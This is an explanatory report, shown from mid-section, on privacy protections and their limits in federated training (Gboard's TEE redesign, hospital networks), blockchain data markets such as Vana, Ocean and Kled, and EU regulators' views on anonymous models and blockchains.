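Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hospital must be authorised ($a$), the hash must match the file ($I$), the signature must be valid ($S$), and the update must belong to the current round and not repeat an earlier one ($F$). In the tests, the system accepted a valid update and rejected an altered one, a repeated one and one from an unauthorised sender.

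On one dataset with 100,000 patients, 20 rounds took 37 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for ordinary federated training. Most of the extra time went into training the GAN. Verification took only 0.045 seconds, although this excludes the time a real blockchain needs to confirm entries.

Das and colleagues report that iGRAIL improved accuracy by more than 5% on two large diabetes datasets. On the first, accuracy rose from 91.2% with ordinary federated training to 96.3%. But only 8.5% of the patients had diabetes, so a model that labeled every patient healthy would be 91.5% accurate. iGRAIL detected 63% of the 1,700 diabetics in the test data and missed about 640, while ordinary federated training detected 90% and missed about 170. iGRAIL also raised about 100 false alarms, compared with 1,600 for ordinary federated training. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the lower detection rate is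 a serious concern in medicine.

The privacy results are hard to interpret because noise is added to the critic in the description of the method, which protects the generator, but to the disease model in the description of the experiments. The published privacy budgets therefore don't establish how well the synthetic data protects real patients' privacy. On the cancer dataset, which has only 569 records, the budget was between 34 and 125, far above the values practitioners consider reasonable. The experiments also don't measure how realistic the synthetic patients are or whether the generator copied real patients' records.

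In the sabotage test, ordinary federated training broke down after an attacker began interfering in the sixth round, while iGRAIL stayed stable. But the two faced different attacks. Ordinary training averaged in a harmful update, while the blockchain versions received an update that the attacker had altered after signing, which the checks are designed to reject. Das and colleagues concede that a harmful update from an authorised hospital would pass all the checks, and that stopping it requires a different defence, such as robust averaging.

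### What a ledger adds to a contract

A ledger lets anyone verify which key holder made each entry and in what order the entries were made. In the drug company's purchase, it would show that the hospital permitted the program on Monday, that the money was in escrow on Tuesday, and that the hospital posted the generator's hash on Thursday. Neither side could later change the dates or swap the generator. But the hash would look just as valid if the hospital had invented half of its patients or if the generator reproduced Anna's file.

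The three hospitals and the drug company could get most of this without a blockchain. They know each other's identities and can go to court, so they could sign a contract, pay through an escrow agent, and have each party sign every entry in a shared log and keep a copy. An altered entry would then not match the other copies. Google's public log of its approved software makes tampering visible in a similar way. Srivastava and colleagues write that D2M would work with any distributed system, and that they chose a blockchain for more transparent and reliable accounting of payments. J.P. Morgan's proposal also keeps a trusted entity to combine the updates.

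A written contract can also make the hospital liable for invented records, let the buyer send an auditor, and forbid the buyer to search the generator for patients. The only penalty a smart contract can impose is keeping a deposit. If the deposit is 6,000 euros and the leaked files are worth more than that to somebody, leaking them can still be profitable.

A ledger has an advantage when a dishonest operator might tamper with a record. For example, the operator of a TEE could restore an old copy of its stored state to hide how much of the privacy budget the program has used. If the program records each use on a blockchain before it releases a result, the operator can't erase the entry, but the program must still check that it is reading the latest entries. iGRAIL uses its ledger to reject repeated updates, but not to track the budget.

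Blockchains are also useful when the sellers are strangers in different countries and the sums are small. If 1,000 patients each sell access to their own file for ten euros, no lawyer will draft a contract for each sale, and patients won't sue a foreign buyer over so little. A smart contract can hold and release the payments automatically, if transaction fees are low enough. But such a market also makes it easiest to sell files from invented patients, and the obvious remedy is to have each patient's hospital sign the file.

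## Federated training in deployed systems

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best documented case of federated training with real users. Its language models suggest the next word and help correct typing errors. They can also produce text one predicted word at a time, which makes them small generators, although their purpose is to help people type.

### The keyboard before the redesign

In the original system, each phone computed an update from what its owner had typed and sent only the update. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) described this as a way to do machine learning without storing the data in the cloud. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google combined this approach with secure aggregation and other protections.

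By February 2024, Google had trained every neural next-word model in Gboard with differential privacy, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). These models, more than 30 across at least 15 countries, had privacy budgets from $\varepsilon = 0.994$ to $\varepsilon = 13.69$, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. By the usual standard, the model with the lowest $\varepsilon$ had strong protection, while the one with the highest fell short of reasonable protection.

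People outside Google could not verify these numbers. With a lot of effort, a phone's owner could inspect the software on the phone, but nobody outside could check the server program that added the noise. Google's earlier method for discovering new words had a similar weakness. Phones added some noise themselves, but the strong guarantee held only if the server did not look at individual phones' data, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains.

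### What a phone checks before it uploads

In the system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026, the phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and Google's servers do all the training inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The system reuses the chain of trust that Google built for its statistics. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the key service's software and the access policy. Only a TEE that matches the policy gets the decryption keys. For training, the policy includes the full text of the training program. The TEE that runs the program, called the root, can assign parts of the work to other TEEs, called workers, after checking their attestations.

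Because the policy contains the program, publishing the policy also publishes the program, and Google can't switch to a different program after the upload. By contrast, a company with an ordinary database could find a new use for the data a year later. The log also stops Google from showing auditors a harmless policy while sending certain phones a different one, since phones reject any policy that isn't in the log.

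### More phones and less noise

The old system could use a phone only if it was charging, idle and on Wi-Fi when the server formed a group, and only if it stayed that way until it had finished computing. In the new system, the phone has little to do and can upload whenever it suits. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model, with 3,000 rounds and 6,500 phones per round in both cases:

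| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 days of training | about 6 days of collecting, then training |
| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million of 35.5 million available | 17.8 million, every one that uploaded in time |
| Average turns per contributing phone | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The old system left out 27 million available phones, of which 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The server was also more likely to pick phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times. The old model therefore learned more from some people's language than from others', while the new one weighted all uploads about equally.

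Having all the uploads available at once also reduces the noise needed for privacy. Google trains these models with DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds and works best when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. For an English model, the servers had 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 per round, going through them all takes about 1,800 rounds, so no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, a phone could take part eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds in between. For the same privacy budget, $\rho = 0.232$, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

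Google then tested new English models on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The best new model had a privacy budget of $\rho = 0.215$, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. People typed about as fast with either model and changed about as many of the suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The new model's budget is a third of the old one's in $\rho$, but the improvement looks more modest on other scales. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. The best possible attacker, starting from even odds, could guess whether a particular phone took part with about 63% accuracy for the new model and 71% for the old one.

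The typing test is good evidence about the keyboard, because millions of people used the models in everyday life. It is weaker evidence about generators, because a model that only ranks suggestions can leave typists no better or worse off and still write poor text.

### Ten million parameters and one company

So far Google has used the new system to train models with up to 10 million parameters. Larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between the root and the workers. Running a trained model takes far less computation than training one, and Cheu and colleagues report that Google's related system for statistics already runs a model of about 4 billion parameters inside TEEs to sort transcripts from the Recorder app by topic.

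Key expiry also limits how long training can take. If the decryption keys expire after 30 days and collecting the uploads takes six, training has to finish in the remaining 24. Outsiders can't verify that the key service deletes expired keys on time, because the service has to rely on the operator's clock. Phones reject expired keys, so an operator that set the clock back would get no new uploads. This is a good incentive to keep the clock accurate, but a weaker one for an operator that has already collected the data it wants.

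The part of the code that processes each user's data separately can also stay private. The DP guarantee still holds, apart from side channels, because clipping and noise come afterwards. But auditors can learn less about the purpose of the training. For example, a secret step could keep only messages that mention a political party. Every individual would have the same protection as before, but the model would learn how that party's supporters write, and auditors could not see this from the published program.

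The operator can also see which encrypted uploads go into each round, though not what they contain. Daly and colleagues expect that hiding which uploads are used would let them prove a smaller privacy budget with the same noise.

All the performance figures come from Google. Outsiders can read the program and the log but can't repeat an experiment on millions of keyboards. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model in these experiments, so either system may be capable of better results.

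### Millions of people's typing on central servers

In the redesign, phones send encrypted typing data to Google's servers, which store it with data from millions of other people. This gives up federated learning's best-known feature, keeping data on the device.

Google's engineers argue that control over data matters more than where it is stored. In the old system, users' text stayed with them, but they could not check what the server did with their updates, which can also reveal text. In the new system, only programs made public before the upload can decrypt the data. *Confidential Federated Computations*, the 2024 paper describing the design, states that the operator cannot access the decryption keys. If a court ordered Google to hand over someone's typing data, it could provide only the encrypted upload, unless it attacked its own hardware.

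The case against the redesign is that a failure of its protection could expose more data. *Confidential Federated Computations* promises protection only "so long as the TEEs' confidentiality and integrity properties hold", and researchers have already extracted attestation keys from such hardware. In the old system, a dishonest server that defeated secure aggregation would have obtained the updates of 6,500 phones per round and would still have had to reconstruct text from them. In the new one, anyone who tricked the key service with a forged attestation could read the training data of 17.8 million phones directly. The Spanish data protection agency's argument for federated learning, that a breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data behind a model, no longer applies once the data is in one place.

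The new system protects people better against a company that might quietly misuse data but won't tamper with its own processors, while the old one protects them better against a thief or government willing to tamper with them. Google had a strong practical reason to accept this tradeoff, since phones are too weak to train large models and too unreliable to take turns on schedule. Three hospitals with their own servers have neither problem, so they could use TEEs to combine their updates while keeping the patient files on site.

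### What hospital networks train

Most research on federated training in hospitals uses simulated sites. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found only six that trained across real, separate sites. In 36 of the 68, the only privacy protection was that the data stayed local, and only seven used differential privacy.

Shi and colleagues describe a study that used 906 CT scans from institutions in two countries to train a model to outline the pancreas. Its outlines scored an average of 73.1% for overlap with the correct ones, while the models that each institution trained alone scored 60.3% and 65.1%. But with only two participants, each can work out the other's exact update.

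Reviews of other fields report similar findings. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* covers 22 studies, nine of which used real data from several sites, and all of them trained models to predict or diagnose. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers mental health, finds that most studies add no formal privacy mechanism and that none uses secure aggregation.

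The live networks also mostly train models that classify or predict. Hospitals across Germany trained one that marks regions in tissue images, and *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* provides the software for others to copy the setup. In September 2026, ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported that seven hospitals were using real clinical records to test a platform for heart data.

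The Cancer AI Alliance, which four large American cancer centers founded in 2024, comes closer to training a generator. Most of its eight pilot projects make predictions, such as which patients need early radiation to protect their bones. But in one, researchers are fine-tuning a large language model on health records to predict a patient's later diagnoses, treatments and test results, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025). The Foresight model in England learned the same task, so this model too could in principle write invented patient histories.

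The alliance says it protects patient data by de-identifying it, keeping it behind each center's firewalls, and sharing only the model's parameters. A firewall keeps intruders out of the database but doesn't limit what the parameters reveal. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the radiation project, told Fred Hutch (2026) that "the federated learning idea is what we've always done in medicine", since doctors publish their results and not their patients' files. The comparison is limited because a journal article typically contains a few dozen averages, while a language model has billions of parameters, enough to store whole records.

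The US National Cancer Institute runs a second network, in which four centers are adapting MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, to match patients with clinical trials, according to the institute's *Federated Learning*. Each center trains a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and the network combines the adapters. Sending only an adapter greatly reduces communication, but the adapter is still computed from patient records and needs the same protection as any other update. The institute doesn't mention DP or secure aggregation in its description.

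MedGemma generates text, so this network is adapting a generator too. Neither the institute nor the alliance's members mention plans to release the resulting models or to publish synthetic patients made with them. Outside medicine, the start-up Flower AI and the blockchain project Vana developed Collective-1, a text generator.

DP is still new in live hospital networks, even for plain statistics. Hospitals in Toulouse, Reims and the Paris area compared the treatment of lung cancer patients before and after the first wave of COVID-19, and also tested DP. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* presents this as the first known real-world study to combine federated analysis with DP.

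Some operators acknowledge that federated learning has privacy limits. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, still under development, shows researchers only summaries such as record counts until each hospital approves their project. The platform's paper, *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, states that a federated architecture "alone cannot guarantee privacy" because even summaries and models can reveal sensitive information. Other operators advertise the technique as privacy-enhancing. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* explains that the term there means less exposure of individual records and some protection against attacks, not a guarantee of privacy.

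### Banks that share and banks that pool

Banks use federated training to look for fraud. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 financial institutions. The shared model found known frauds twice as often as a model trained on one institution's data. The ten million transactions were artificial, so the trial exposed no customer data but also didn't test the model on real fraud. Swift plans to use real transactions in a second phase. It says the trial combined federated learning with privacy-enhancing technologies but doesn't specify which.

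This trial used synthetic records as input rather than generating them. The most practical use of such records in finance may, for now, be letting banks test a shared system before trusting it with customer data.

Five banks in Singapore have begun to pool their transaction data to spot scams instead of keeping it separate, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). If competing banks can agree to do this, the obstacles to a central database vary from place to place, and federated training has to compete with simpler arrangements.

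### Leaks that nobody would notice

Deployment reveals things that no simulation would. In Gboard's deployment, for example, 20.5 million available phones never received any work. Deployment also shows whether people accept a model's suggestions, and whether hospitals' lawyers and IT departments will allow a connection at all.

The absence of reported breaches is very weak evidence of privacy, because these attacks take nothing that would be missed. The coordinator receives model updates legitimately and can try to reconstruct a patient's letter from one months later on its own computer. A buyer can likewise search a finished generator for real patients unnoticed. Physical attacks on TEEs may also leave no trace, and Google's public log lists the programs allowed to open the data, so it would not show someone bypassing them.

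Even if the stolen information surfaces, the victim can rarely tell where it came from. Anna's diagnosis is also in the files of her insurer, her pharmacy and her family doctor. If each leak from a federated network had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered and traced to its source, the network could leak 50 times and there would still be a 95% chance that nobody had traced any of the leaks.

Regulators don't have to wait for a leak, as the Swedish privacy authority's warning about the heart failure pilot shows.

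A network can also test its own privacy by having one hospital add invented patients with unusual combinations of illnesses to its training data, then having a team at another hospital try to recover them from the shared model. If the team succeeded, that would show that real patients were also at risk. Failure would be only weak evidence that they were safe, but better evidence than an absence of complaints. The Cancer AI Alliance's members and the National Cancer Institute describe no such test in their accounts of their networks.

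## Blockchain data markets in operation

Individuals, not hospitals, supply the data in the blockchain markets that report large numbers of users. One of these markets is Vana, which Anna Kazlauskas and Art Abal started as a class project at MIT. It relies on a law that lets people export their data from most large platforms. According to Winn's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, users upload the exported data to an encrypted digital wallet and decide which models may train on it. They can also join a data DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that pools its members' data and uses a blockchain token to govern how the data is used and sold.

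In February 2024, Reddit agreed to let Google train on its users' data for $60 million, and the users had no part in the talks. The first data DAO, r/datadao, started on Vana that April, according to Vana's *Build with user-owned data*. The same year, an engineer proposed using Vana to train a model that writes Reddit posts. More than 140,000 people contributed their posts, comments and messages, set the terms of use and kept ownership of the model.

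Winn writes that Vana preserves privacy because it doesn't expose identifiable information. The article, a profile of the founders on MIT's own news site, describes no test of that claim. A generator could expose someone without printing a user name, for instance by reproducing a comment in which a person describes a rare illness and the town they live in. Messages add another problem. If an export includes both sides of a conversation, the other person's words enter the pool without their consent.

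The Reddit group later considered moving to Vana's main network. The proposal to its members, posted on the voting site Goverland, listed better data sales as one reason, so the group apparently wanted more buyers.

### What went into Collective-1

On 26 March 2025, Vana and the start-up Flower Labs, also known as Flower AI, announced a larger text generator, Collective-1. Kazlauskas said it had 7 billion parameters and used private data from more than a million Vana users, in a post that Raymond shared in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*. The goal was to reach 100 million users.

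In the announcement, Vana listed the kinds of data on its network, including social media messages, health and sleep measurements, locations and readings from cars, but did not specify which of them the model would learn from. The network held "tens of millions" of data points in total, which is very little for a model of this size. If 50 million of them were messages of 50 tokens each, they would add up to 2.5 billion tokens. Developers usually train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens or more, so the private data would make up at most 0.25% of the total, and the rest would presumably be public text. The model could still reproduce private data despite its small share, since GPT-2 reproduced passages that appeared in only one of its training documents.

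The announcement doesn't establish that the private data stayed with the people who contributed it. Flower Labs cited its experience in training models on graphics processors around the world, but this only means that the computers were far apart. Some researchers call any such distributed training "federated learning", as Clark noted in *Import AI 380* (2024) about a team that had trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Distributing the computation doesn't protect anyone's records if one party sends the data to all the computers. Kazlauskas called the partnership "a path towards" training across millions of users, so training at that scale was still a plan in March 2025.

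Flower published a guide to the intended setup:

1. Each data DAO runs a computer that has access to its members' data and acts as one participant in federated training.
2. A coordinator, which may be part of Vana's own computing layer, combines the updates.
3. The developer starts the training from a command line and never deals with the participants directly.
4. The coordinator passes the finished model to the developer, and the contributors get paid.

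In this setup, members hand over their data before any federated step begins. The operator of the Reddit group's computer could read the messages of all 140,000 contributors unless the computer used a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to the guide, the computer can use an ordinary processor or a TEE "depending on the trust level". Flower recommends that the coordinator ideally combine updates only inside TEEs, but that protects the updates, not the pooled messages they are computed from. Federated training of this kind keeps one data DAO's records from another, but it does not keep members' records from their own data DAO.

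A hospital also holds all its patients' files, but it needs them to treat the patients, whereas the members of a data DAO create a central collection to sell access to it. The size of these pools helps privacy in one way, because an update computed from many thousands of people's text probably contains far too many tokens for today's gradient inversion attacks. The greater risk is that the finished model memorises some of the text.

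Differential privacy (DP) would limit that risk, but the companies do not mention it in the announcement or the guide. Vana's *From the Foundation* lists posts up to October 2026, including the announcement of Collective-1 but no release of the model. Flower could have released it elsewhere, or the companies could have used it only internally. Without the model, outsiders cannot try to extract training records from it or check how well it writes.

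The guide also does not specify how much contributors earn. It suggests paying them for the amount of data they supplied or for how much the data improved the model, though improvement is harder to measure. Flower warns that developers have to handle inconsistent data, since users upload all of it themselves.

### A few dollars each

By September 2025, more than a million people had contributed data to Vana's pools. The company told Axios that a typical payout was "roughly a few dollars" (*New wallet app lets users store their own training data*, 2025). At three dollars each, payouts to a million people would total $3 million, but a typical payout is not an average, and some contributors may have earned much more.

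Kazlauskas told Winn that one person's data isn't worth much until it is pooled with data from tens of thousands or millions of others. Payouts are low because the pool's value is split among so many people. If a data DAO with a million members made a deal as large as Reddit's $60 million deal with Google, it could pay each member $60 before costs.

Vana has also rewarded participation with its own token, VANA. It planned to issue tokens in four six-month phases and reserved most of the first phase's tokens for data DAO creators and early contributors. These rewards come from the project rather than from data buyers. In March 2025, Vana changed the rules so that a data DAO's rewards depend on trading volume, the number of unique contributors and data access fees, according to its *Q2 Ecosystem Release* (2025).

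Only the access fees depend on a buyer wanting the data. Two traders can raise the trading volume by selling the same tokens back and forth, and one person with 50 accounts can pass for 50 contributors. Vana therefore relies on computers called data validators, which are supposed to check that each contribution is unique and belongs to the person who uploaded it. Vana offered a fixed return of 6% a year to people who staked tokens on this system, meaning they locked the tokens up as security.

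Rewards paid in tokens also lose value when the token does. The crypto data site DefiLlama listed VANA at $1.11 in June 2026, 97% below its peak of $35.23. The project was due to release another 9.1 million tokens within days, about 30% of the number in circulation. The tokens in circulation were worth $34.2 million, less than the $43 million that investors had put into Vana by DefiLlama's count.

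Sales of the data itself seem to have developed slowly. In September 2025, Vana opened Playground, where developers can browse dataset descriptions and synthetic samples. Vana wrote that developers would be able to query the datasets directly "in the future", if the group that owns each one approves. Synthetic samples are a sensible way to let buyers look before they pay, provided they don't contain near-copies of real records.

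### Answers instead of datasets

Vana has since moved its emphasis from pooled training data to permissions granted by individual users. It completed a rebuild called the Vega upgrade on 21 September 2026. Users now issue grants that specify who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long. An app can also request an "operation", an answer computed from the data. In Vana's example, an app requests a measure of how someone slept last week and receives a number without holding the week's measurements.

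Vana has changed its vocabulary too. Its current style guide replaces "DataDAO" with "Data Collective" and advises against "user-owned", the term the company had used to introduce Collective-1. The groups still exist, and Vana's website lists ones for women's health, wellbeing and data from wearable devices. But an app that answers questions about one user's sleep has a different purpose from a model trained on a million people's messages. The app's answers are also personal data, so an operation reduces what the app learns but doesn't make the user anonymous.

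Vana reported 1.5 million users in autumn 2026, compared with more than one million in April 2025. Its figures for a three-week contest in summer 2026 give a better idea of actual use, with 18,000 people bringing their data to 43 new apps, an average of about 420 per app. Developers now pay a fee in VANA or a dollar-pegged digital currency each time they read a person's data, and a public dashboard shows the number of reads. The dashboard should eventually be better evidence of demand than the number of users, because faking reads costs money and anyone can create many accounts for free.

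Ocean Protocol's compute-to-data is also meant to give buyers answers instead of datasets. It is closer to what the three hospitals need because the records stay on the seller's server. Ocean Protocol's *What is Ocean?* recommends it for selling private data and for sharing scientific data with less legal risk. The documentation doesn't give the number of jobs or sellers, or an example of a hospital that uses the service. It shows that the service exists, but not how much anyone has used it for health records.

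Ocean's documentation now presents a network of "Ocean Nodes" alongside compute-to-data. People can rent out idle computers through the network, and developers can use them to train models. A hospital that runs compute-to-data on its own server doesn't need the rented machines. If it sent patient files to one, it would have to trust hardware owned by a stranger.

### Licences for the files themselves

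Another project lets buyers see the records and concentrates on proving that they have the right to use them. Story, which had built a general blockchain for intellectual property, became the DATA Foundation in June 2026. It launched a registry called Trace, which records each contribution's origin and usage rights and pays the contributor. Its main partner is Kled, an app that pays people for uploading photos, videos and documents. According to the press release in Brave New Coin's *The DATA Foundation Launches to Tackle AI’s Multi-Billion Dollar Training Data Bottleneck* (2026), the foundation and Kled were registering 1.5 billion records.

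In October 2026, the foundation said it would move the network to Sui, a general-purpose blockchain. It gave no completion date and plans to keep its old blockchain running during the move. The Sui Foundation invested $30 million, according to *DATA Network Moves to Sui for AI Data Provenance* (Jones, 2026). Sui will record the licences and who has had access, while a storage network called Walrus will hold the data, according to *Sui Bets on AI Data Rights With DATA Network Migration* (Smith, 2026). Both articles appeared on a crypto news site that marks its texts as "generated", and they largely summarise the companies' announcements, so they are not independent confirmation.

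Buyers very probably receive the records themselves. According to the October press release in Brave New Coin's *DATA Network joins Sui and Walrus to scale the supply chain* (2026), AI developers will have one place to get training data, with the original files stored on Walrus under access control. Access control lets authorized users open the files, whereas compute-to-data only lets approved programs run on them. Kled also sells the data it collects, including medical datasets, to large companies and AI labs.

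This differs from training without access. If the three hospitals registered their patients' letters this way, the drug company would have a clear record of its right to use them, and its staff could read every one. Secure aggregation and TEEs would be irrelevant because the developer could already see the records. The developer could still use DP to limit what the trained generator reveals to others.

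The press release gives the example of a nurse who describes a patient's night in her own words. According to the release, such descriptions belong to the people who generated them. The nurse can consent to the recording and collect the payment, but the buyer hears about the patient's illness. Trace would correctly record the nurse's permission but would have no entry for the patient's permission.

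### What the published figures measure

| | Vana | DATA Network and Kled | Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Data or answers, under a grant that users can revoke | Very probably the files | A program's results |
| Size, by the project's own count | 1.5 million users, over 100 apps and groups | 250 million registrations; about 200,000 Kled contributors | No figures in the documentation |
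| Payment | Typically a few dollars per person | "Hundreds of thousands of people" paid | The buyer spends tokens that represent access |
| Project token | VANA, 97% below its peak in June 2026 | DATA, to be exchanged one for one on Sui | Separate tokens for each dataset |

The DATA Foundation announced 1.5 billion records in June, but in October it put the total since launch at just over 250 million. The two numbers may count different things, such as records that Kled held and records that Trace had processed. Kled claimed in May to receive 3 million files a day, and the registry was handling about 3 million contributions a day in October, so much of the registry's traffic may come from that one app.

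Kled's own figures also need some explanation. The company told Pluboard that it had received more than a billion uploads (*Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs*, 2026). At 3 million a day, that would take 11 months, but the app had left its test phase only four months earlier. The test phase may have been long, or uploads may once have been more frequent.

Outsiders can confirm some of this. Token prices are public, and the market research firm Sensor Tower ranked Kled among the 100 most popular apps in Nigeria's app store. But the companies themselves report the numbers of users, uploads and people paid. More importantly, most of these numbers measure supply. A registration means somebody offered a file, not that an AI developer bought it. Smith notes that the real test of the DATA Network is whether companies regularly license data through it.

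### Black screens and forged passports

The most specific public evidence about the quality of such data comes from Kled's withdrawal from Nigeria in May 2026. Kled's founder, Avi Patel, said that 95% of uploads from the country were fraudulent. They included black screens, duplicate photos, images from the internet and AI-generated images, according to Sakwa K (2026), in *Data Startup Kled Flees Nigeria After 95% of Uploads Flagged as Fraudulent*. Some people also tried to register as Japanese citizens with altered passports, and Patel counted more than 500 forged Japanese identity documents in 48 hours.

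Advocate.ng's *Kled AI suspends Nigerian operations due to fraud allegations* reports that the 95% fraud figure comes from a sample of 10 million uploads that Patel reviewed. It also reports an argument about bias against Africans. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the sample, and "fraud" seems to cover everything from forged passports to accidental duplicates. Kled blocked everyone in Nigeria, including people who had sent genuine files, but kept the app open in the rest of Africa.

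The fraud wastes payments and also affects generators, because a model trained on AI-generated images learns from another model's output instead of real photographs. Invented medical records would be harder to detect than black screens. Kled found the fakes by inspecting files, which is difficult in a market like Ocean's because the buyer never sees them. A registry entry doesn't help detect fakes either, since a black screen gets as valid a receipt as a real photograph. Patel became the DATA Foundation's chief data officer, in an advisory role, the month after the Nigerian ban.

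Vana records when a user issues, uses or revokes a grant, and it controls the decryption keys so that nobody can decrypt the data without a valid grant. Withdrawing consent by revoking a grant therefore stops future reads, but it doesn't delete copies that an app has already made or undo the training of a model that has already used the data. If a buyer has downloaded the file itself, only the licence forbids further use.

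A blockchain ledger is poor at detecting breaches. It can show that a company read someone's sleep data on Tuesday under a valid grant, but if an employee copies the data on Wednesday, the ledger has no record of it.

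## What data protection regulators say about federated training and blockchains

European regulators consider federated training a good way to reduce risk, but they do not exempt it from data protection law. In their joint 2025 paper, AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, list several advantages. A hospital sends out parameters instead of patient files, which fits the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. The hospital also keeps control of the files, so others can't easily reuse them for a new purpose. It can also more easily show that a project is proportionate when it assesses the project's risks.

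Minimisation here applies only to what leaves the hospital, since the hospital still trains on just as many files. The two authorities also say that personal data may appear in the local files, the updates and the models. They propose that hospitals should establish before training begins whether anyone can extract information about a patient from the updates. They say the answer depends on the case, but expect that reconstruction may not be possible in most cases. This now looks optimistic for small federations that train on short texts, because a participant has since recovered whole sentences from a combined update.

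The paper describes the technology and is not an official EDPS position. British advice is more direct. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), written from the regulator's perspective, tells organisations to combine federated training with other privacy techniques if they find such a risk.

### When a trained generator counts as anonymous

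The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital that sells a generator needs to know whether the generator is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish authority put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

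- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The test takes into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost and the time they take. A generator that only hospital staff can use may therefore pass the test even if it would fail once published online.

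If the three hospitals train their generator without DP and sell it to the drug company, they would have to show that it resists attack, since attackers have extracted training records from other generators. The EDPB accepts passing a test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks tested. It lists membership inference and the reproduction of training data among the things to test. The distance tests that many synthetic data companies use would be weak evidence, since they do little to detect membership risks.

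With DP, the hospitals have a much better argument that the generator is anonymous. The EDPB names DP as a technique that regulators should look for, though it sets no value of $\varepsilon$ and treats no single measure as conclusive. At the hospitals' budget of $\rho = 0.2$, an attacker who wrongly identifies one outsider in 1,000 as a patient in the training data can correctly identify at most about seven in 1,000 of the real patients. If the person was equally likely to be a patient or an outsider, such an identification would be right about seven times in eight. This calculation assumes an attacker who already has the other 999 files, whereas the legal test concerns realistic attackers, so DP protects against more than the law requires. The hospitals must still document how they trained and tested the generator, since a regulator that can't confirm that it is anonymous may find that they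 failed in their duty to demonstrate compliance.

If the generator fails the test, it is itself personal data. The drug company would then need a legal basis for keeping it, and an exception that allows the use of health data.

### Anonymous to the buyer but not to the hospital

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case concerned comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published for consultation in July 2026, apply this ruling.

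They also give a test for deciding whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data. Suppose the drug company enters Anna's age, sex and postcode and the generator returns a diagnosis. If a generator trained without Anna's record would return the same diagnosis, the company has learned something about people like Anna, which does not make the generator personal data. If only the version trained on her record gives that answer, the generator fails this part of the test. DP limits this kind of difference between the two versions. Under the draft, if one patient remains identifiable in a set of 10,000 synthetic records, the hospitals must treat the whole set as personal data unless they handle that part separately.

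The draft makes it harder for a coordinator to argue that updates are not personal data. If the hospitals hire a company to combine the updates, the company may have no way to link them to a patient. But the EDPB judges whether data is personal from the perspective of the organisation a contractor works for. A hospital has the files and knows which records it used, so it is best placed to connect an update to a patient. The company should therefore probably treat the updates as personal data, even if it could never reconstruct a record itself.

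Whether the data are personal for a buyer that acts independently depends on the buyer's own means of identifying patients, plus any it could get from others. If the buyer is likely to pass the generator on to someone who can identify patients, the data count as personal for the buyer too. A contract that forbids the buyer from trying to identify patients helps, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal ban.

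In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would narrow the concept of personal data. The governments' compromise text of 21 May deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed it, as Tar (2026) reported on 1 July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The governments still had no common position at that point. The GDPR's definition therefore stayed as it was, and the change since 2024 has come from the court and from the EDPB's reading of it.

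### Erasing an entry that nobody can alter

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, but a blockchain keeps every entry. The EDPB published the final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. The final version changed little from the 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. "Technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", the EDPB writes, and if a blockchain was not designed to allow deletion, complying may mean deleting the whole chain.

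Its main advice is to keep personal data off the chain. Where a market needs to prove that a file existed or has not changed, it can store a stand-in on the ledger and keep the file elsewhere. The stand-ins differ in how well they protect people:

- **Encrypted data** remain personal data. If the hospital deletes the key, nobody can read the entry until someone breaks the encryption, and a blockchain may outlast the encryption.
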